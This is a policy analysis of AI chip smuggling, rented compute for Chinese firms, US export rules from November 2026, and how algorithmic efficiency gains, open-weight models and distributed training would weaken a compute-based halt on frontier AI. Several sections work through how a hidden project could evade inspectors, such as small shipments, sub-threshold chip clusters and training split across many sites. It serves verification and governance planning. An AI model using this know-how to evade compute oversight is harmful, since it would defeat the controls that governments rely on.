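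The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for a frontier training run. Nobody has shown publicly where they are, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none went to China.

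American officials confirmed in November 2026 that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. On 25 November the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell it goods covered by US export rules, as Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* explains. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He was out of the job for 11 days.

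Prosecutors have proved far less smuggling than they allege. One of the few cases to end in a plea deal, that of the company Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

### Rented chips

Renting computing power moves no hardware across a border, so export controls did not normally apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs those controls, had advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

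ChinaTalk's April study estimated that Chinese companies could access about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents through foreign clusters, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, listed the clusters that Chinese companies had reportedly built or leased abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. He then ran a simulation that also allowed for unreported clusters. In October he still put the number at "almost another million" on top of the chips in China.

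Other estimates are similar but no firmer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented capacity at about one million in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. That forecast predates the new American rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000, the amount in known deals, to 9 million, the amount that might have been available to rent. Its author thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth.

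The newest count, in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (24 November), is 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents in clusters large enough for frontier work. The article also lowers the rented share of China's computing power from more than a third to about a fifth. Together, these figures imply that China's total is about six million H100-equivalents or more, over twice ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million. Such a large revision in seven months is a good reason to treat all these numbers as rough.

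Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Zakaria doubted in April that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and Southeast Asia. The delay is probably not a serious obstacle, because chips exchange most of their data during training with other chips in the same building, and the developer can be anywhere.

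Rented chips are also much easier to find than smuggled ones. Epoch AI tracks several foreign data centres that probably have Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of their combined capacity. Smaller deals are more scattered. For example, the Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s.

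### Licensed sales

Chinese companies have also legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's April study. The estimate ranges only from 395,000 to 570,000 because Nvidia and AMD, as public companies, report much of what they sell.

Nearly half of this computing power came from the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports. Either government can therefore stop the legal trade.

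In January 2026 the US government began considering licences to export the H200 and similar chips. Exporters have to show that American buyers will not face shortages, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its total because nobody had confirmed the orders by April. Demand is high. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would provide nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent for frontier work. BIS returned every application without acting on it.

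| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000–1.6 million | Suppliers and customs officers before arrival; afterwards only China |
| Rented chips | About 1 million in April 2026 (ChinaTalk) | 600,000–1.8 million | The data centre, its host government or the United States |
| Legal purchases, without the H200 | 460,000 by April 2026 (ChinaTalk) | 395,000–570,000 | The United States before export; afterwards only China |

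### The rule of 19 November

BIS announced a rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other restricted countries.

A chip's score in these units is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

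989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it starts renting more than this amount to Chinese companies, even if it bought the chips legally years earlier. Companies that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS later confirmed the deadline as 17 February 2027. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments.

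The rule has two large gaps. It does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts systems that only recommend things such as videos or products. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepted that the customer mostly used the computing power to recommend videos, much of the rented capacity could be exempt.

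BIS may also have exceeded its powers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. A company that lost its Chinese customers could cite that support in court.

The limit of 758 chips would be much too high for a halt. At 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement in less than six weeks. But the difficult part of the rule is making data centres find out who their customers are and tell a government. If they learn to do that, an authority could then lower the limit.

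### Nvidia's order to stop shipments

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Cloud companies did not know how to apply for the new licences, according to the story, which CNA ran as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for one project that planned to serve ByteDance. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues.

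It is unclear how long the halt will last. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) calls it temporary and cites a source who says Nvidia has a way to eventually release the delayed orders.

Chips had reached Chinese users through Southeast Asia for years, but one company's instruction stopped the main legal supply within days. This is strong evidence that governments have power over the few firms that matter. The earlier leakage seems to have continued largely because nobody with the power to stop it was willing to. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS could already have attached conditions on cloud use to its export licences but had not done so. Nvidia was making a great deal of money in the region. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales elsewhere.

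The order also shows that a broad stop can be simpler than a selective one. Nvidia halted shipments to everyone in the four countries while it worked out who was allowed to buy, which also delayed American companies' projects. Export controls constantly require officials and suppliers to separate permitted customers from forbidden ones. They would not have to do this for new chips if a halt closed the chip factories.

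However, Nvidia's order affected only new deliveries, not the chips already in Johor or those that smugglers had taken to China. US enforcement is also now uncertain, according to ChinaTalk, which reports that Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* expects American policy to settle somewhere between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in a deal with China.

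### What the rule might cost Chinese developers

In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented capacity the rule removes would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half of the rentals would delay it by five or six months. This estimate covers only hardware, and Chinese models could fall behind by less if their developers copied more from American ones.

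A source told Reuters that the restrictions could push Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027 (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Someone familiar with Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all access to foreign chips. Both sources are anonymous, and both companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem.

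80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* uses this dependence to challenge the common claim that the United States cannot slow down because China would catch up. Chinese models are only about six months behind, but the essay argues that they could not keep up without American help. If so, an American halt that also cut off rented chips would slow China too, though it would not stop China, which has its own chips and factories.

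### The two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear legal authority over rented computing power, which would make the November rule much harder to challenge in court. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

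As introduced in Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location and requiring exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Location checks could have shown much sooner whether Megaspeed's missing processors were still in Malaysia. This bill has not become law either. Hindustan Times reports that bills to restrict chip technology stalled for more than a year but have since gained support in both parties because of the Nvidia scandal.

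### What the leaks predict about a halt

A small leak of chips matters much more in a halt than in a race between countries. If 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 reached China, the balance with the United States would barely change, but those 200,000 chips would be enough for a very large hidden site. Epoch AI estimates that three times as many chips have been smuggled.

A secret project would also have to bring its chips together. Many Chinese dealers handle orders of a few hundred chips, and at 300 per order, a buyer would need more than 300 purchases to collect 100,000. If the project moved them in 20 shipments of 5,000, and inspectors had a one-in-four chance of noticing each shipment, the chance of all 20 escaping notice would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. This calculation overstates the inspectors' chances, because a route that works once will probably work again. The Supermicro and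 Megaspeed cases suggest that one company can move or lose tens of thousands of chips before anyone intervenes.

The speed of detection is a bigger worry. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, the indictment came long after the US government put a hold on shipments to the company involved. Investigators who catch smugglers after a year can still punish them and trace their earlier deals. But in a halt, inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s within the roughly three months that a frontier training run takes.

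Smugglers now draw on a chip supply that grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that they moved 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. A halt that closed the factories would end the flow of new chips, and anyone who wanted more would have to take them from data centres that inspectors were already watching. However, the remaining chips would be worth more, so thieves and corrupt operators would have a stronger motive to take them.

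Smugglers today also have a safe destination for their chips. A Chinese company that buys restricted chips breaks American law, but it can install them openly at home, where the government has little reason to interfere. Under an agreement that included China, Chinese police and inspectors would be looking for the same chips. If China stayed out, smuggled chips would add to the computing power that the halt did not cover. Today's smuggling is therefore a fairly good guide to how a halt led by the United States alone would work, but a much poorer guide to one that both countries enforced.

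Rented chips would cause less trouble in either case. They are mostly in a few large buildings outside China, and the operator, the local government or the power company could switch them off. Malaysia already plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But some owners in the region are now trying to sell chips they can no longer rent out to Chinese companies, and a badly planned halt could lead far more owners to sell. To prevent this, governments would need to buy the chips, or register them and forbid their movement before banning the work that made them profitable.

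Chips already missing when a halt began would be the hardest to deal with, because closing the factories would not recover them and most cannot report their location. The Chip Security Act would help only with chips exported after its requirements took effect. Each quarter of delay adds millions more chips that nobody can check remotely.

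## Efficiency gains and the falling number of chips needed

Closing the factories would stop the number of AI chips from growing, but existing chips would become more useful as researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A hidden cluster too small to train a dangerous model at the start of a halt might be able to train one a few years later. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing the change, because a better training method doesn't add heat or power use that they could detect.

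Efficiency gains are probably the most serious technical weakness in the argument from chip concentration, because they reduce the number of chips needed. How soon they would matter depends on how fast the necessary computation falls, and the main published estimates of that rate range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and an equally capable one takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. The gains come from better model designs, training methods and training data.

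Ideally, researchers would train models using old methods and modern amounts of computation, but this would be very expensive. Instead, they compare existing models by release date, scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and the amount of computation used in training. Developers often keep that amount secret, so there is little data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from an equation for the error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of text:

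L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, including E, the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text, and looked for the yearly growth in that effect that best fitted past results. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year.

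Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they needed families of models that differed in size but not in method. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models in each. These gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly fall in computation for a fixed score was:

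exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated fall in the number of chips needed depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate k. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty. For each of several levels on a capability index, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, then drew a line through them. The computation needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

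Each trend line is based on only a few models, and the results for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on Scher's full post suspected that the high figures came from two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200. The commenter still doubted the method but forecast a fall of almost 13-fold over the following year at one capability level, which is fairly close to Scher's best guess.

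### Why the estimates differ

The threefold estimate covers an earlier period and only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Since then, developers have made large gains in later stages, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer. Scher's data include those gains, but they also understate the total computation some recent models need, because a reasoning model needs less computation for training partly by using more each time it answers a question.

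Scher's measure also differs in that it tracks how quickly developers match a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Latecomers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train their own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the computation. Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes models they knew to be distilled.

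During a halt, a secret project could use distillation to copy an existing model, so Scher's faster rates may apply. A project trying to surpass every existing model would have no stronger one to learn from, so the slower rates are probably a better guide.

All these estimates could be badly wrong. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the threefold estimate, reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, because the method assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. The author's best guess has still risen to tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

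Two other figures give the low end some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists the 2024 result with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei and another estimate of about threefold. The last figure comes from the falling price of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

### When a small group of chips would be enough

Epoch AI estimates that the developer xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of this size takes about 162,000 H100s. If efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, the time until N chips could do the same job in 90 days is:

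t = ln(162,000 ÷ N) ÷ ln r

The table applies this to three group sizes. Satellites would probably find an unconcealed group of 10,000 chips but could easily miss one of 1,000. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored.

| H100s available | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 1,000 | 4.6 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
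| 16 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

These times are counted from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a project with 10,000 chips could match Grok 4 in early 2027, one with 1,000 chips in spring 2028, and one with 16 chips in the second half of 2030. If it improves sixtyfold a year, 1,000 chips would have been enough by October 2026.

The calculation assumes that the rates continue for years, that the hidden project has access to the best methods, and that it wants to finish within 90 days. A project willing to train for a full year would need a quarter as many chips, which would bring each date forward by about nine months at the sixfold rate.

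Grok 4 may also be a misleading starting point, because xAI seems to have used more computation than it needed. Epoch AI notes that about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Starting from GPT-5 would shorten the times by about 11 months at the sixfold rate and about a year and a half at the threefold rate.

The most important assumption, by contrast, makes the table's times too short. The table treats Grok 4's computation as enough to produce a dangerous system, but people have used Grok 4 since 2025 without a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much more computation a dangerous system would take. Each tenfold increase in the computation needed would add about 2.1 years to each time at the threefold rate, 1.3 years at sixfold and seven months at sixtyfold. If a dangerous system took 100 times as much computation as Grok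 4, a group of 1,000 chips would need more than five years at the sixfold rate.

### The largest clusters gain too

Better methods help developers with large clusters as well as those with small ones. If a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can match Grok 4, a company with 162,000 chips can use the same methods to train a model equivalent to Grok 4 trained with sixteen times the computation. In a race, the developer with the small cluster stays behind for as long as the one with the large cluster keeps training, and each year's best models may still need enormous clusters.

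During a halt, inspectors would stop the large clusters from training new models, while a hidden group would keep improving its own until it passed the best model anyone had. How long a halt would last therefore depends little on the number of chips used at the frontier. It depends on the number needed to reach a fixed level of danger, which keeps falling.

Efficiency gains would also weaken a halt that capped the size of training runs but let research continue. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' capability score rose by about 0.55 a year. Better methods could raise it by about 0.3 a year with no increase in computation, although estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3, a cap on computation would slow progress by a little under half. This assumes that researchers could keep finding improvements at the same rate without larger runs, which is one of the main points in dispute.

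### Whether the gains work at small scale

The study behind the threefold estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where past improvements came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. From other research, they estimated that the untested innovations contributed another factor of less than ten, which puts the total gain for small training runs under 100-fold.

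They think most of the missing gain came from two changes that save more computation as training runs grow. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of model, to the Transformer, which nearly all of today's leading language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the computation to reach a low standard of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If this trend continued to the size of a typical notable run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the saving would be about 350-fold. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

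If future improvements also work best in large runs, a halt would slow progress more than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on computing power, including regulation, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". But their finding is much weaker evidence that small groups of chips are safe. Sixteen H100s, the smallest group in the table, perform about 4.9 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly four times the 2023 figure in their calculation, so even this group could benefit from most of the gains they describe.

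The evidence for the trend itself is also limited. The researchers' largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. They tested no innovations made after 2023.

Better data may explain much of the recent progress, and its benefits may depend less on scale. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year even though training runs grew little. Better data would explain this more easily than a few innovations that work only in large runs. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, including problems with checkable answers for models to practise on.

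Small developers can use these improvements only if they hear about them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up when everyone shares the same gains. If companies keep their methods secret, small developers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared. Secrecy at the leading companies might therefore delay a hidden project, though a spy or a former employee could end the delay.

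### Whether inventors need large experiments

A halt would end the largest experiments. If researchers need them to make progress, the rates in the table would fall by themselves.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation went into developing each. About half could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

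This finding may be compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because Barnett counted innovations, while they measured how much each one saved. Half of the innovations might provide only a small part of the total gain. The history of the two most valuable changes supports both findings. In 2017 Google researchers trained the original Transformer on eight Nvidia P100s, which are much slower than H100s, so even a very strict limit would have allowed it. Researchers at DeepMind found a better balance between model size and data by training more than 400 models, then confirmed it with a run of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have had to approve that run in advance.

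Researchers may also need large runs to find out which of their ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers limited to such models might have dropped the idea.

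Barnett also found that the computation used to develop the more demanding innovations had been doubling every year. If that continues, a limit on experiments would block a growing share of new ideas. A ban on large runs would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress noticeably, but would not stop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hardware controls and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's chips.

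### Starting from an existing model

A hidden project could start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Many developers publish their models' weights (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and train them further. If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months, models close to the state of the art would already be public when a halt began.

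Governments could not take these models back. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. They would also fit in the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could run such a model, though slowly. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy of a model is gone, even if a company had kept the model private.

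Most plans for a halt would allow today's open models, but the danger is that someone could improve them. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single improvement made after pretraining is usually worth as much as increasing the original training compute 5- to 30-fold. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Two new improvements worth tenfold each would in principle make it equivalent to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run.

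The combined gain would probably be smaller in practice, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold saving from several pretraining innovations combined, whereas multiplying the separate savings had predicted 21.7-fold. Many of the known improvements are also already in gpt-oss-120B, so a project would have to invent new ones.

MIRI's lower limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, is meant to prevent this, but 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach it in about six months. A secret project with a few dozen chips could therefore exceed the limit within weeks or months, and inspectors would be unlikely to find it unless someone disclosed it. Governments could do more by stopping companies, before a halt began, from publishing the weights of stronger models.

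### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to avoid inspectors by splitting a training run across many small groups of chips at different sites. Ordinary training needs faster connections between chips than the internet provides, but newer methods let each site update its own copy of the model many times before the sites combine their results, so internet connections may be enough.

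Public runs of this kind are growing, but they are still small. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion adjustable values, on about one trillion pieces of text at sites on three continents. In early 2026 another group trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion values, on about 1.1 trillion pieces of text over the internet. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per value for each piece of text:

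6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is eight times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1 and almost half of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Distributed training is therefore much closer to threatening a strict ban than a ban on runs the size of today's largest, which it is still far from threatening.

If distributing the training didn't slow it down, about 20 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A criminal network or a small state agency could manage 20 sites. Matching Grok 4's training run would take about 10,000 sites, and buying, powering and maintaining them in secret would be very difficult. Better algorithms would reduce the number of sites needed, so distributed training and efficiency gains are more dangerous together than either is alone.

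In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory in unmonitored groups of chips, because a site with little memory cannot hold a large model. They could also reduce the number of chips that people may keep without monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic. He expects that skilled developers could hide some of that traffic, and a lower chip limit would bring inspectors into many more universities and small companies.

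### AI systems that do AI research

So far these estimates have mostly reflected the work of human researchers. The rates might rise sharply if AI systems did the research instead.

The effect would depend partly on how much progress extra research produces. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, where r is now the return on research, not the yearly rate used above. If r is greater than 1, better AI and faster research could keep accelerating each other. If r is below 1, the process would gradually slow down. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall both above and below 1.

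These estimates mostly don't account for the possibility that new methods need large training runs to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms increase capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. AI researchers might then make a large algorithmic advance, but developers would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit. Under those conditions, a halt on large runs and chip production would also restrain automated research.

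The Epoch AI essay leans towards the view that shortages of computing power would prevent an explosive acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year. A gain that large would reduce the number of chips needed in the Grok 4 example from 162,000 to two. The estimate is one person's informal guess, but even a much smaller probability would matter for a policy meant to last decades.

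Automated research would be a particular problem for plans that let people keep using existing models. If a model were good enough at AI research, copies of it could look for better algorithms using only a few chips each, while the chips appeared to be doing permitted work. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

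### What a ban on research could slow

Most of these problems would be smaller if researchers stopped looking for more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on distributed training. They would enforce the ban through laws, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

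Even a partly successful ban could add years of delay. If it slowed efficiency gains from sixfold to twofold a year, a group of 1,000 chips would need about seven years to match Grok 4 instead of three, and a group of 16 would need 13 years instead of five. No one has good evidence of how much a ban would slow these gains, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research.

A ban would probably work best on the large, open part of the field. Companies could not advertise for staff to do forbidden work, journals and conferences could not publish it, and universities would stop teaching it. Few people can now advance the most capable systems, so intelligence agencies might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. Those who stayed in public view would have trouble testing their best ideas without large clusters.

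It would do much less about small experiments and existing knowledge. A few people with eight chips could keep working in private, and nobody could withdraw the thousands of papers already published. Better data would be especially hard to control, because writing difficult mathematics problems with solutions is ordinary educational work until someone uses them to train a model. Banning such work outright would interfere with many harmless activities.

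Governments would also struggle to convince one another that they were obeying the ban. A state may refuse to let foreigners into its classified research programmes even if none of them involves AI, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window*. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. A ban on human research would also be much less effective once AI systems could do the research, so governments would need to impose it before developers built those systems.

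Without limits on research, governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 about three and a half years after its release, or around the start of 2029. Lowering the limit tenfold would delay this by about 15 months, but it would also forbid more harmless projects and require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the starting threshold were conservative and the slower estimates of progress were right, governments might restrain AI for a few years without such restrictions, but hardly for the decades that some advocates want.
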